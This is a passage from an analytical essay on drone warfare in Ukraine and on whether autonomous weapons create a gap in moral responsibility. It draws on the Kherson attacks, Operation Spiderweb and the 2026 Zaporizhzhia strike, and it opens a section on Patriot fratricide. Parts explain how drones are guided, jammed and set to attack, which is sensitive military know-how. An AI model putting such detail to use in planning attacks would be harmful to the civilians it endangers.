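Drones have also widened the zone of combat at sea, where there is no front line. Ukraine, which has hardly any large warships, attacked the Russian fleet at Sevastopol with uncrewed explosive boats in October 2022 and sank several Russian ships with similar boats in early 2024. Operators steer them by satellite over hundreds of kilometres. Later boats carried anti-aircraft missiles, and Ukraine says that one shot down a Russian helicopter in December 2024 and that others shot down two fighter jets in May 2025. Russia moved most of its larger ships east, away from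 Sevastopol. It has also tried to destroy the boats more than 50 kilometres out with *loitering munitions*, drones that circle until the operator picks a target.

### Living in the zone

Darkness used to protect soldiers as they moved, but thermal cameras, which show body heat, have removed much of that protection. A Ukrainian officer told NPR that moving at night was "even more dangerous" than by day. He described a group that took four hours to walk one kilometre because it had to hide each time a drone came over.

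Russian crews also land fibre-optic drones on rooftops or beside roads and switch them to a low-power mode. According to the institute, the drones can lie there for several weeks. The pilot reactivates the drone when a vehicle approaches. It works like a landmine, except that the pilot looks at the vehicle first and can let it pass.

The wider combat zone has made it much harder to supply soldiers and evacuate the wounded. Near Dobropillia in 2025, Ukrainian soldiers walked up to 14 kilometres to bring equipment to the front because driving was close to suicidal. DW's *How Ukraine's war effort against Russia has evolved* (2026) reports that soldiers now stay in cramped shelters for weeks or months. In Večernji list's *Smrtonosna zona duga oko 20 km*, an anaesthesiologist says that a wounded soldier often has to walk or crawl up to five kilometres to reach an armoured vehicle. Some wait days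 or weeks for evacuation.

Robots can take over part of this work, but Russian crews hunt them as well. NPR also found that ground robot operators don't know how to move a wounded man safely, and medics don't know how to drive the robots. A training group is now trying to teach both skills together.

Civilians still live inside the belt. In July 2025 Ukraine temporarily banned them from parts of a highway that ran at least 25 kilometres behind the front, and crews hung nets over roads to catch drones. According to UN News (2026), the UN human rights office found that short-range drones have impeded evacuations and aid and left some communities more isolated. ODIHR (2026), the human rights office of the OSCE, reports that thousands of people in Russian-occupied front-line communities in Kherson region remain cut off from essential services.

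The UN counted 226 civilians killed by short-range drones in 2024 and 580 in 2025 (Kyiv Independent, 2026). In July 2026 alone, it counted 111 killed and 710 wounded by these drones, more than in any earlier month of the war (Frontliner, *The drone sees its target*, 2026).

### Operation Spiderweb

Drones can also reach a distant target if they are launched near it. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, used small, short-range drones that it had smuggled into Russia to attack bombers at several air bases, including Belaya in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Trucks carried the drones close to the bases in wooden cabins. The SBU then opened the cabin roofs by remote control, and the drones took off.

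Zelensky said that Ukraine used 117 drones, each with its own operator. The SBU claimed that the drones hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that they hit about 20 and destroyed about half of those.

The pilots reportedly controlled the drones through Russia's own mobile phone network. Video and commands arrive late over such a link, which makes it hard to fly a small drone by hand. Footage from the attack appears to show ArduPilot, a free autopilot program that keeps a drone level and on course between commands. The SBU later said that if a drone lost its signal, software took over, followed a planned route and set off the warhead when the drone reached its designated target. It isn't public how many of the 117 drones finished their flights that way, and no outsider has tested how well the software worked.

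Ukraine had prepared the attack for about a year and a half, so the people in charge had plenty of time to decide. They had also chosen a kind of target that is easy to recognise, strategic bombers on runways. It was clear who was responsible, since Zelensky announced the operation with pride and named the head of the SBU as the man who had reported its success to him. The truck drivers' role is more troubling. Russian media reported that they didn't know what they were carrying, and if so, they helped to cause the attack without deciding anything.

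### The last stretch of flight

A radio-controlled drone is most likely to lose contact with its pilot just before it hits. As it dives, trees and buildings block the signal, and jamming gets worse because the jammer is usually close to the target. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so if the pilot's transmitter is 10 kilometres away and an equally powerful jammer is 100 metres away, the jammer's signal is 10,000 times stronger than the pilot's when it reaches the drone.

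Last-mile guidance lets a drone continue towards its target if the link to the pilot fails. The pilot flies the drone towards the target as usual and marks it, such as a vehicle, on the screen. The software stores what the marked object looks like, finds it again in each new image and steers the drone to keep it in the centre.

Skilled pilots are also scarce, and each one normally flies a single drone at a time. In August 2025 Ukraine set out to kill the pilots of Rubikon, Russia's elite drone organisation, which has since struggled to expand without losing quality. Software helps less experienced pilots hit more often. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the success rate of attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A unit would then need fewer than two drones for each hit on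 average, instead of five to ten. This reduces the money spent on each hit, and reduces the pilots' time even more.

The pilot still makes the most important decision, which is whether this vehicle or this person is a lawful target, but loses the chance to change his mind. A drone at 100 kilometres an hour needs 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres, and if a child runs into view during those seconds and the link is dead, nobody can turn the drone away. An artillery crew has even less control, because it can never recall a shell, which may be in the air for a minute. Unlike a shell, though, a drone can switch targets, because its tracking program can confuse two similar cars as they pass each other. If that happens, whoever approved the software shares the responsibility.

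Russia's Chernika-2 reportedly uses software to compare the ground below with stored images and reach a position that somebody chose before launch. Neither this software nor last-mile guidance picks the target, but Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that some drones in Ukraine can increasingly do so when jamming cuts off the pilot.

### What the pilots in Kherson could see

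The city of Kherson lies on the right bank of the Dnipro river. Ukraine retook it in November 2022, when Russian forces withdrew to the left bank. From July 2024, Russian pilots flew drones across the river and attacked people walking, cycling or waiting for a bus, and also hit ambulances.

The main investigation is *They are hunting us* (2025), by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022. The Commission interviewed 91 people from the area, examined more than 300 videos of attacks and worked out where 124 of them had taken place. It documented attacks in the city and 16 other places along more than 100 kilometres of river. By May 2025 almost 150 civilians had died, according to official figures. A 47-year-old woman said she was walking her dog when two drones approached. She tried to hide under a bush, and they dropped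 an explosive on each side of her.

The Commission concluded that the pilots had known whom they were attacking. The cameras gave them a clear view, most of the attacks took place in daylight, and the investigators found no soldiers or military equipment at the places and times they examined. The Commission classified the individual attacks as war crimes. Because the attacks were widespread, went on for more than ten months and must have needed planning and supplies, it also found that Russian forces had acted under an organisational policy and committed murder as a crime against humanity.

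In each of these attacks, a person saw the victim and chose to strike, so the decision can be attributed to someone even though the pilots worked through a screen from across a river, safe from the people they attacked. The pilots were also under little time pressure. Some chased people over long distances, and a pensioner on a bicycle doesn't force a quick decision. A low battery is a weak excuse too. An FPV drone on a one-way flight has to hit something or go to waste, but most of the drones in Kherson dropped their explosives and could fly home, so a pilot in doubt could have turned back.

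Kherson is therefore evidence against the simplest form of the worry, that reach alone creates a responsibility gap. It did not create one there or in Kabul. The Kabul team watched for hours and misunderstood what it saw, while the pilots in Kherson, according to the Commission's findings, understood what they saw well enough.

HRMMU separately verified 3,030 civilian casualties from short-range drones up to April 2025. Ukrinform's *Russian drones deliberately target civilians in frontline areas* reports that Russian attacks on Ukrainian-held territory caused 89 percent of them, and that Kherson region had 62 percent of the casualties in that territory, with 179 people killed and 1,481 injured.

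HRMMU has also verified civilian casualties from Ukrainian drones in occupied areas, although there were fewer in the first half of 2026 than a year before (United Nations in Ukraine, 2026). Russia accuses Ukrainian pilots of attacking civilians on purpose. The Commission couldn't determine whether this was true, partly because Russia gave it no access and answered none of its questions (United Nations in Ukraine, *UN Commission says Russian drones target civilians and destroy infrastructure*, 2025). By September 2025, the Commission had found similar Russian attacks along 300 kilometres of the river, in three provinces.

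The Commission linked the attacks to Russian forces and the videos to particular units, but this does not identify the person who decided on each attack. To show which pilot flew which drone, a prosecutor would normally need flight logs or the testimony of someone who was there, and Russia holds most of that evidence. In Kherson, nobody can make the pilots and their commanders answer for what they did.

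### Orders, videos and points

Much of the evidence from Kherson came from channels on the messaging service Telegram, which posted hundreds of drone videos, often with music. The footage could only have come from the drones' own feeds, and the Commission concluded that the drone units, or people closely connected to them, appeared to run the channels. Posting videos of civilians being hurt is itself the war crime of outrage upon personal dignity. The videos also gave investigators a better view of these attacks than journalists had of the Kabul strike for months.

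The channels also published threats. One post in October 2024 included a map of a "red zone" and announced that "our teams will destroy any transport" inside it. Another stated that any movement there was a target. If these posts reflect the pilots' real orders, movement in the zone is enough for a pilot to attack, without checking whether a person is a soldier. But under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, an order to commit crimes against humanity is always manifestly unlawful, so a pilot can't use it as a defence. The commander who gave the order is guilty as well, and several people can each be fully responsible for the same attack.

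Rewards influence pilots less directly. Ukrainian drone units upload videos of their hits and, once reviewers have checked them, earn points to spend on drones and other equipment. In 2025 the government raised the reward for killing a Russian soldier from 6 points to 12, while a tank was worth about 40. Russia has paid soldiers cash bonuses for destroying enemy equipment.

Points can encourage restraint or haste, depending on what earns them. A soldier captured with the help of a drone is worth 120 points. A unit that cares only about its score should therefore try for a capture whenever the chance of success is better than one in ten, if trying to capture a soldier takes the same resources as trying to kill one. But the scheme also creates time pressure, because hits earn a unit more drones, which it can use to score more hits. This gives a pilot a reason to identify a blurred figure near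 a trench as a soldier. It is unknown whether this has ever changed a decision. The officials who set the point values influence what pilots look for, and they share responsibility for the results they could have foreseen.

The reviewers mainly check that a hit is real. The same video could show whether the person targeted had his hands up or was already wounded, if someone checks for this and keeps the recording. Last-mile guidance makes this harder because the drone can continue its attack after jamming cuts the link. The pilot's recording ends when the link is lost, so the final seconds are missing unless a second drone was filming from above.

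## The Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026 and the argument that nobody is responsible

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. According to Ukrainian investigators, the drone had no pilot and its software chose the target. People had watched the car in Kabul and the pedestrians in Kherson before they fired, but if the investigators are right, nobody was watching this petrol station through the drone's camera. Some philosophers have argued since the 2000s that such a weapon can kill without anyone being responsible. The strike is a useful test of that argument because people made many of the decisions behind it.

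### A drone without an antenna

Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, died in the attack. Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, died later of their injuries, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

*The New York Times* published the main account on 24 August. Its sources were Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of this drone and of others that struck the city. All of them were Molniyas, the cheap winged model that Russian pilots normally steer by radio. Meduza (2026), a Russian news site in exile, summarised the evidence:

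- The drones carried video cameras but had no antennas for a link to an operator.
- The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted a radio signal.
- Inside the drones, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American chip company Nvidia makes for robots and computer vision. It costs a few hundred dollars.
- The computer wasn't encrypted. It held images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that showed what kinds of objects the software had learned to recognise.

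The experts worked out from this how the attack probably went. Somebody programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and loaded the images. On the way, the software compared the ground with those images, so it needed neither satellite navigation nor a radio link, both of which Ukraine jams. Near the station, the software searched the camera picture for an object it had been trained to recognise, probably a propane tank, and steered the drone towards it.

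International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* explains that developers train this kind of software on thousands of images to recognise a broad category such as "military truck" or "person". The software normally scores how well each object in view fits the category, and a developer sets the score at which the drone attacks. Lowering that score makes the drone miss fewer real tanks but attack more things that only look like tanks. A one-way drone that finds nothing is lost anyway, so the developer has a reason to set the score low. The setting in this drone isn't public.

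The drone never reached the tanks. The Insider, another Russian outlet in exile, reports that it failed to get around a nearby building, and Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* adds that it crashed into a wall. The Ukrainian site Glavcom describes the building as residential. So three people died because the drone steered badly, not because it confused a propane tank with something else. A human pilot aiming at the same tanks might have hit the same wall.

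### How good the evidence is

Many outlets carried the story, including Semafor in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), but they took it from the *Times*, so their reports don't confirm it independently.

Ukrainian reports from before the attack provide some support. On 1 July the state-funded Russian outlet Life.ru repeated a complaint by Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, about a Molniya that had attacked a Ukrainian military site with only a camera and a computer on board. Two days later the Ukrainian channel 24 Kanal reported Beskrestnov's warning that Russian forces had begun to use autonomous Molniyas on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia, and that drone detectors didn't pick them up. (Many detectors work by detecting a drone's radio signals.) Ukrainian crews had already shot down a few in late June, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine's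 Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped "Molniya" Drones for the First Time* (2026).

The Insider reports a more independent check by Nvidia, which confirmed that the reporters' photographs showed its Jetson Orin. Nvidia denied selling the module in Russia and said it couldn't track every device that other companies resell. But the *Times* article doesn't show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people, and the photographs Nvidia confirmed show the computers from two other drones, which had stayed largely intact.

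A missing antenna is good evidence that no pilot was steering, but it doesn't prove that the software selected a target. A drone could fly to a stored position and explode there, as cruise missiles have done for decades. The claim that this one searched for a tank is plausible, but it depends on code that Ukraine's experts have examined and outsiders have not been able to check in public. Ukraine also has an interest in this account being believed, because it wants Western governments to stop such chips from reaching Russia.

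In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), the philosopher Robert Sparrow makes the clearest challenge so far. He accepts these facts but doubts that the drone was fully autonomous, because people chose the petrol station, decided that the drone would attack gas cylinders and launched it. He compares it with the Harpy, an older Israeli weapon that circles over an area until somebody switches on an air-defence radar and then dives at the radar. The strike seemed new to him in that the weapon was Russian, used a widely available chip and killed civilians.

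An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* also thinks it is too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons. But he describes an operator guiding a drone to an area, where it searches for the target and identifies it alone. Ukrainian officials say almost exactly this happened in Zaporizhzhia. Both the Harpy and this drone still count as autonomous weapons in the usual military sense, because nobody has to approve the target after launch. Sparrow's argument about responsibility depends on a more demanding definition of "autonomous".

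### Earlier claims, from Libya to Bakhmut

Kateryna Bondar, the analyst who estimated the hit rates of guided drones, called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system had killed civilians. Each qualifier is needed because people had claimed similar firsts before.

In the best-known case, a United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that drones, including the Turkish Kargu-2, had hunted retreating soldiers in Libya in 2020. According to the panel, these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't show that a Kargu-2 was in autonomous mode during any particular attack, or that one had killed anybody, although some newspapers reported the first killing by an autonomous weapon. The manufacturer said that an operator has to approve the target.

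Ukraine's military intelligence took apart recovered V2Us, a type of Russian attack drone, and found the same Nvidia computer, along with parts from American, Japanese, Swiss and Chinese companies. It concluded that the V2U navigates by comparing the ground with stored photographs and can select targets by itself. Recovered hardware can show what a weapon can do, but usually not what it did in a particular fatal attack.

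Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a June 2026 *New Scientist* report on an earlier Ukrainian test. A Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed that about two years before the report, ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. They reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. If this is true, an autonomous drone had killed people long before the Zaporizhzhia attack. However, the claim comes from a company that makes such drones and may profit from a reputation for advanced technology.

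Ukraine also tests software in Russian-occupied Crimea that selects targets independently, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister. No deaths from those attacks have been reported. Both armies are therefore working on the same technology, so any answer about who is responsible has to apply to both.

### The people behind the drone

The drone's last choice was small compared with the choices that people had made before it took off. Their names aren't public, and one person may have done several of these jobs, but the attack required at least the following decisions:

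- Developers trained the software. They collected images, chose the categories it would recognise and decided how sure it had to be before attacking. If the code does include propane tanks, somebody wanted drones to find propane tanks.
- A planner chose this petrol station and prepared the terrain images for the route.
- A crew launched the drone. Since it had no antenna, they knew, or could easily have seen, that they wouldn't be able to call it back.
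- A commander approved the trial. According to Ukraine, Russia had been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, so somebody with authority had decided to try out experimental weapons on a city full of people.

Nvidia's computer was part of the cause too, but the company had no say in the attack. It is responsible at most for how carefully it monitors its resellers. That issue became more pressing in August, when Ukraine's military intelligence reported finding a Jetson Orin with a production date of March 2025 in a new Russian cruise missile. Western countries had restricted such exports well before that date.

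None of these people had to hurry. The petrol station posed no immediate threat, and the planner could have taken a week to choose. Only the last part of the flight was too fast for careful human thought, and the designers had left people out of that part altogether. Their reason was military, because jamming and hills don't limit the range of a drone that flies without a radio link, and the force needs fewer pilots and no relay drones. But leaving out the link also removed the only person who might have seen Bubynets and turned the drone away.

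### From unpredictable machines to a gap in responsibility

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the problem its name in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He was writing about learning machines in general, not weapons in particular. When an ordinary machine causes harm, people blame the manufacturer or operator, who knew or could have known how it would behave. But a learning machine gets its rules from data and experience. Matthias thought that its makers and users are in principle unable to predict everything it will do, so it would be unjust to blame them. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

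Robert Sparrow applied a similar idea to war three years later. In *Killer Robots* (2007) he asked whom we should hold responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally be a war crime. His example was an aircraft with advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered, an act for which a human pilot would face trial. The aircraft has reasons, perhaps that prisoners are a burden, but none that could justify the killing.

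The combined argument runs as follows:

1. People deserve blame for a killing only if they had control over it or could have foreseen it.
2. The programmers can't control or foresee what an autonomous weapon will choose to attack.
3. The commander who sends it can't do so either.
4. The machine can't deserve blame, because it isn't the sort of thing that anyone can punish.
5. There is no other candidate, so nobody is responsible for the killing.
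6. A just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow had separate reasons for clearing the programmers, the commander and the machine. He compared programmers to parents, who aren't to blame for everything their grown children do. If the programmers warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong target, he thought responsibility would pass to whoever decided to use it anyway. But the commander doesn't choose the target, and Sparrow thought that the more a weapon really chooses for itself, the less fair it is to treat the person who sent it as if he had aimed a gun. He ruled out punishing the machine because punishment makes sense only for someone who can suffer from it, and the machine can't. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the reasoning up to this point the "no appropriate subject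 of punishment" objection.

The last step is separate from the others, because one can agree that nobody is to blame for a death and still deny that this makes the weapon wrong. Sparrow needs the link to just-war theory to conclude that the weapon should be prohibited.

### Did anyone control or foresee these deaths?

In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) draws on *guidance control*, an idea philosophers first developed for debates about free will. To have it, a person must be able to think an action through beforehand, take moral considerations into account and change course because of them. In Devitt's example, an expert archer controls the shot by judging the wind and waiting for a lull, even though she can't steer the arrow after releasing it. A novice who shoots without thinking about his skill or the conditions lacks that control.

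The planner, the crew and the commander controlled the attack because they could all have thought about it and called it off before the launch. Nobody could steer the drone in its last seconds, but an artillery crew can't steer a shell in flight either, and the crew still controls the attack.

We blame the novice archer if he shoots in a crowded park, even though he lacks control and the first step of the argument would therefore excuse him. His fault is that he fired when he knew, or could have known, that he couldn't direct the arrow. The requirement of control is reasonable only if it also covers the earlier decision to fire or launch, and then it no longer excuses the people who launched the drone.

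Foresight is even less of an obstacle to assigning responsibility in this case. The planner could have known that there are usually people at a petrol station, that propane explodes and that houses stood nearby, even though nobody could have predicted that the drone would hit that wall or that Bubynets would be near it. A petrol station is normally a civilian object. It can become a military target if an army depends on it for fuel, but even then the attacker has to weigh the danger to the people there. Most of the wrong lay in the human decision to send an explosive drone to the station, whatever object the drone picked when it arrived.

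Matthias could reply that nobody can foresee a learning machine's mistakes. This is true of each single mistake, but a commander who sends many drones can foresee that some will make mistakes. Suppose a drone model attacks the wrong object in 3 of every 100 flights. A commander who launches 200 can't know which will go wrong, but he should expect about six wrong attacks, and the chance of none is only about 0.2 percent. Saying that he couldn't have known which drones would go wrong would be rather like throwing stones off a motorway bridge and saying that he couldn't have known which car he would hit.

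The calculation works only if somebody has measured the error rate under similar conditions. A model that performs well on photographs from one city may fail in another, in winter, or when smoke covers the ground. Matthias is right that an army may not know how its weapon will behave. But the Russian commander was apparently running a trial to find out. Ignorance could excuse him only if he had no other way to find out or no choice but to go ahead, and he could have tested the weapon on a training ground.

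Devitt gives another example, of a drone that normally identifies targets using its recognition software, a human operator and other intelligence. If it loses its communications and has only its own camera, Devitt suggests that this may no longer be enough, and the drone may have to withdraw. The Molniya was in that condition from takeoff because its builders had left out the antenna.

### A machine that decides, or a machine that sorts pictures

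The argument that nobody is responsible is stronger for the weapon Sparrow imagined in 2007 than for the Molniya that flew to Zaporizhzhia. Sparrow's aircraft understood that the soldiers were surrendering and chose to kill them for its own reasons, whereas the Molniya matched shapes in a video to a category that people had given it. Both count as autonomous under the usual military definition, but only the imagined aircraft made its own decision to kill after humans deployed it, as another person would.

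Michael Robillard argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* that Sparrow's argument depends on an incoherent idea, a machine that makes real decisions but isn't responsible for them. In his view, a weapon that really decides is a moral agent, and we can blame it. If it doesn't really decide, its apparent decisions are the work of the people who designed and used it, and we can blame them.

Sparrow could reply that children and some animals seem to make decisions without being fully responsible for them. A seven-year-old who fires a gun, for example, has made a decision. The dilemma is therefore weaker than Robillard supposes. But it does show that Sparrow's argument requires a machine clever enough to surprise its makers in a way that breaks their connection to the result, yet not clever enough to be responsible for its own actions. A program that finds propane tanks is nowhere near that.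 Future weapons that run on more general AI models, able to make plans and interpret vague orders, might come closer.

Even Sparrow's example looks different with present technology. The quadcopters near Bakhmut were reportedly set to destroy everything they encountered. If a soldier had raised his hands in front of one, it would presumably have attacked him, because nobody had programmed an exception for surrendering soldiers. The attack would have followed directly from how the machine was set, not from some mysterious choice it made, and anyone who had thought about the battlefield for a few minutes could have predicted it.

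### Where the blame goes if the machine can't take it

Oimann (2023) sorts the debate by whether writers think the responsibility gap exists, whether they see it as a new moral problem and whether they think it is solvable. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a book chapter, denies that autonomous AI causes a gap. Other writers accept at least that the difficulty is real and propose ways to deal with it.

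In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter from a US defence research centre in Hawaii, Lukas Filler argues that AI changes the speed and reach of war but not its moral structure. Neither a rifle nor an algorithm intends to kill, so the intention must belong to whoever authorises the attack. A commander who lets a weapon attack certain kinds of targets within set limits is still responsible for what it does. Filler also argues that it is wrong to use a weapon where nobody can reliably understand how it will behave, and that the chain of command that approves such use is culpable.

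Filler faults the people in charge for the same unpredictability that Matthias thought excused them. Given the facts of the Zaporizhzhia strike, Filler's argument is more convincing. It also explains why the commander who approved the trial may deserve more blame than the crew, who perhaps knew only that they had received a new type of drone.

But it works less well when everyone has been careful. Imagine that the same drone, after two years of honest testing, flies to an ammunition depot far from any houses. The software mistakes a beekeeper's metal drums in a nearby field for part of the depot, and the beekeeper dies, though nobody was reckless. Filler would probably answer with his example of a ship's captain who is asleep when her crew causes a collision. The navy relieves her of command because responsibility comes with the post. This describes the responsibility of office well, but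 it doesn't show that she deserves blame as a reckless captain would. A defender of the gap can agree that the navy should remove her and still say that nobody is to blame for the beekeeper's death.

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, try to close this remaining gap by agreement. Like Sparrow, they hold that somebody must be responsible for everything that happens in a war. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machine does, even if nothing else connects her to it. In exchange, she gets the prestige of the office. Before the drones flew to Zaporizhzhia, for instance, a general would have signed a statement accepting responsibility for every death they caused.

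Under this proposal, families and investigators would know at once whom to ask, and a general who expects to be held responsible for a machine's mistakes would have a strong reason to demand better tests. *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* makes a similar proposal for AI advice on whether to go to war, with oversight bodies taking on responsibility for what the machine contributed.

Yet a signature can't make an innocent person guilty. If I promise to pay for any window that my neighbour's son breaks, I owe the money when he breaks one, but I haven't done anything wrong. Champagne and Tonkens's arrangement creates a duty to answer and to accept a penalty, but it is doubtful that this is also the blame Sparrow was looking for. An army could also abuse the arrangement by giving the job to a colonel whose career is already over, while the people who chose the weapon and the targets carry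 on. Filler warns of something similar, that people at the bottom of the hierarchy may be held accountable while leaders plead ignorance.

### Shared responsibility and the deaths that nobody deserves blame for

Sparrow considers each possible culprit in turn and dismisses them all. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that it is a mistake to look for one person who is fully responsible. Armies already divide responsibility along the chain of command, and Schulzke thinks this solves the problem for robots too. In Filler's version, developers are responsible for the limitations they could foresee, operators for using the weapon in a suitable place, commanders for approving it and states for the rules governing it.

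The approach gives sensible results for this strike. A developer may have done nothing worse than train software to recognise tanks, which an army could lawfully use against a fuel depot. The planner who pointed it at a civilian petrol station can't shift the blame to the developer. The crew could have asked what was at the end of the route, and the commander who approved a trial over a city is responsible for more than this one flight. Their shares of blame don't have to add up to one hundred percent, just as neither of two people who carelessly drop a piano on someone is only half to blame.

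A critic can still reply that dividing the work makes it easier for everyone to do a little less than they should. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, Chateigner (2026) argues that responsibility is spread among designers, operators and policymakers, which creates a concrete gap in accountability. His remedy includes naming in advance who must account for what. The Kabul inquiry shows why this may be necessary, since it found a breakdown involving many people, and nobody was punished.

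This objection is about what happens to responsible people afterwards, and doesn't show that they weren't responsible. If ten people each contribute to a wrongful death and all go unpunished, there is a failure of justice, but not a gap in Sparrow's sense. He thought there was nobody we could *justly* hold responsible. A court, an inquiry or a better record can help when responsible people go unpunished, but couldn't help if there were nobody responsible to find.

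Criminal law can make the first problem worse. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) points out that an accident falls outside the definitions of war crimes if no human had the required intent or knowledge. Someone can therefore deserve serious blame for carelessness without being guilty of a war crime.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reject the assumption that somebody must be to blame for every wrongful death. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), they compare weapons with other technology that people accept although it sometimes fails. A public authority decides what load a bridge must withstand, and engineers build it to that standard. If the bridge falls because the builders used bad steel, they are to blame, and if it falls because the authority set the standard too low, the authority is to blame. But if everyone did their job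 and an extraordinary flood destroys the bridge, people may die without anyone deserving blame, and this doesn't show that it was wrong to build bridges.

Simpson and Müller think the same can hold for autonomous weapons. They care most about whether the weapons distribute risk fairly, especially whether civilians face more danger than they would from the alternatives. Governments would have to decide how reliable a weapon must be and under what conditions an army may use it. If the weapon meets a proper standard and still kills the beekeeper, Simpson and Müller accept that there is a kind of responsibility gap, but they consider it tolerable.

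This seems to be the best answer to the careful case, though the comparison with a bridge has limits. The people who cross a bridge benefit from it and usually belong to the community that set the standard. Residents of an enemy city gain nothing from the weapon and had no part in deciding how many of them it may kill by mistake. An attacking army is also tempted to allow too high an error rate. Simpson and Müller can respond that ordinary artillery already imposes such risks on people who never agreed to them, so the complaint isn't specific to robots. That is fair, but the argument then depends on whether the robot is safer, and an army's own tests may not be enough to show this.

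Their argument can't excuse the Zaporizhzhia strike, which sent an experimental drone to a place where civilians buy fuel while its users were still finding out how reliable it was. Nothing in the public record suggests that any safety standard for civilians existed, let alone that the drone met one.

### Whether naming the responsible people is enough

Sparrow has also put his objection in terms that would still apply if a commander took responsibility for everything a drone did. According to *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to one of his later papers, he argues that an autonomous weapon fails to express respect for the enemy, or even expresses disrespect. *Robots and Respect* objects that autonomous weapons don't really differ from accepted ones on this point. A soldier who fires a long-range missile at a grid reference doesn't see his victims as individuals either.

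Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, argues in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026) that a decade of writing about the responsibility gap has failed to close it in any way that takes moral responsibility seriously. In her view, too much of the effort has gone into making systems comply with the law and into policies for "responsible AI", a term so vague that it may weaken the ethics it is supposed to protect. She sees responsibility as a relation between people, which means being ready to answer to the people an action affects and treating them as humans rather than as data points.

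On this view, the matter wouldn't be settled even if Ukraine identified the developer, the planner, the crew and the commander, and all four admitted what they had done. None of them would have had to think about the student at the petrol station in order to kill her. One had drawn boxes around tanks in photographs, and another had loaded a route. Schwarz's earlier essay, *On the new demise of ethics* (2025), connected this loss of ethical thinking with the capacity to inflict violence on a large scale and at machine speed.

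Filler agrees with much of this. He warns that AI can become a "moral car wash", which lets leaders feel that a technical process has authorised a killing, and he doesn't think obeying the law can replace judgement. But his solution is better commanders, who understand the systems they use and accept the guilt that comes with using them. He even argues that refusing to use AI can be wrong if using it would have spared civilians. Schwarz would rather ask whether what militaries are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future. Militaries could still build far too many drones even if a named commander were responsible for each one.

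The drone pilots in Kherson are a problem for her account, because they saw the people they attacked very clearly and attacked them anyway. Contact with a victim doesn't guarantee that anyone will treat them as a human being, but it does give a decent person the chance to stop. Software like the Molniya's removes that chance for decent and cruel pilots alike. How much this matters depends on how often pilots would have turned away, which nobody knows.

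Schwarz's argument is strongest as a criticism of what armies and regulators choose to work on. It gives much less support to the claim that nobody is responsible, and she doesn't seem to want that conclusion, since she regards responsibility in war as a human affair. Recent comments by Sparrow, who made the best-known argument for a responsibility gap, also weigh against the claim. He still opposes autonomous weapons and expects armies to hand over more and more targeting decisions to machines. But when an interviewer asked him about the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, he pointed to choices people had made.

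## Patriot missile batteries in 2003: a human veto measured in seconds

The crew of a Patriot, the US Army's main defence against shorter-range ballistic missiles, may have a minute or less to decide whether to fire, because the speed of the incoming missile sets the limit, whereas whoever planned the Zaporizhzhia attack could have taken a week. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. British and American investigators examined both errors, making them the best-documented case of inherent time pressure.

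A Patriot battery is a group of vehicles with a radar, a control station and missile launchers. It stays in one place while it works, so it isn't a mobile robot. But its software classifies each object in the sky and can fire at it while the crew is only on the loop, supervising.

### From a radar echo to a launch

Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter, lived with a Patriot battalion before the invasion. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, describes two soldiers sitting side by side in a compartment on a truck, each watching a radar screen. An attack goes through these steps:

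1. The radar detects an object and follows it. Soldiers call the moving record a *track*.
2. The software compares the object's flight path with stored criteria for each kind of threat. One is a ballistic missile. Another is an *anti-radiation missile*, which homes in on a radar's own signal and so threatens the battery itself.
3. The battery sends out a coded radio question, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers automatically. This system is called *identification friend or foe*, or IFF. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an encrypted version, Mode 4, and a simpler unencrypted one, Mode 1. If no answer comes, the software treats the silence as a sign that the object is hostile.
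4. A symbol for the type of object appears on the screens. For a ballistic missile, the crew also sees where it took off and where it will probably land. The soldier on the left can select the track with a joystick to check it, and can open another page of data that shows whether it is flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. The officer on the right is in charge.
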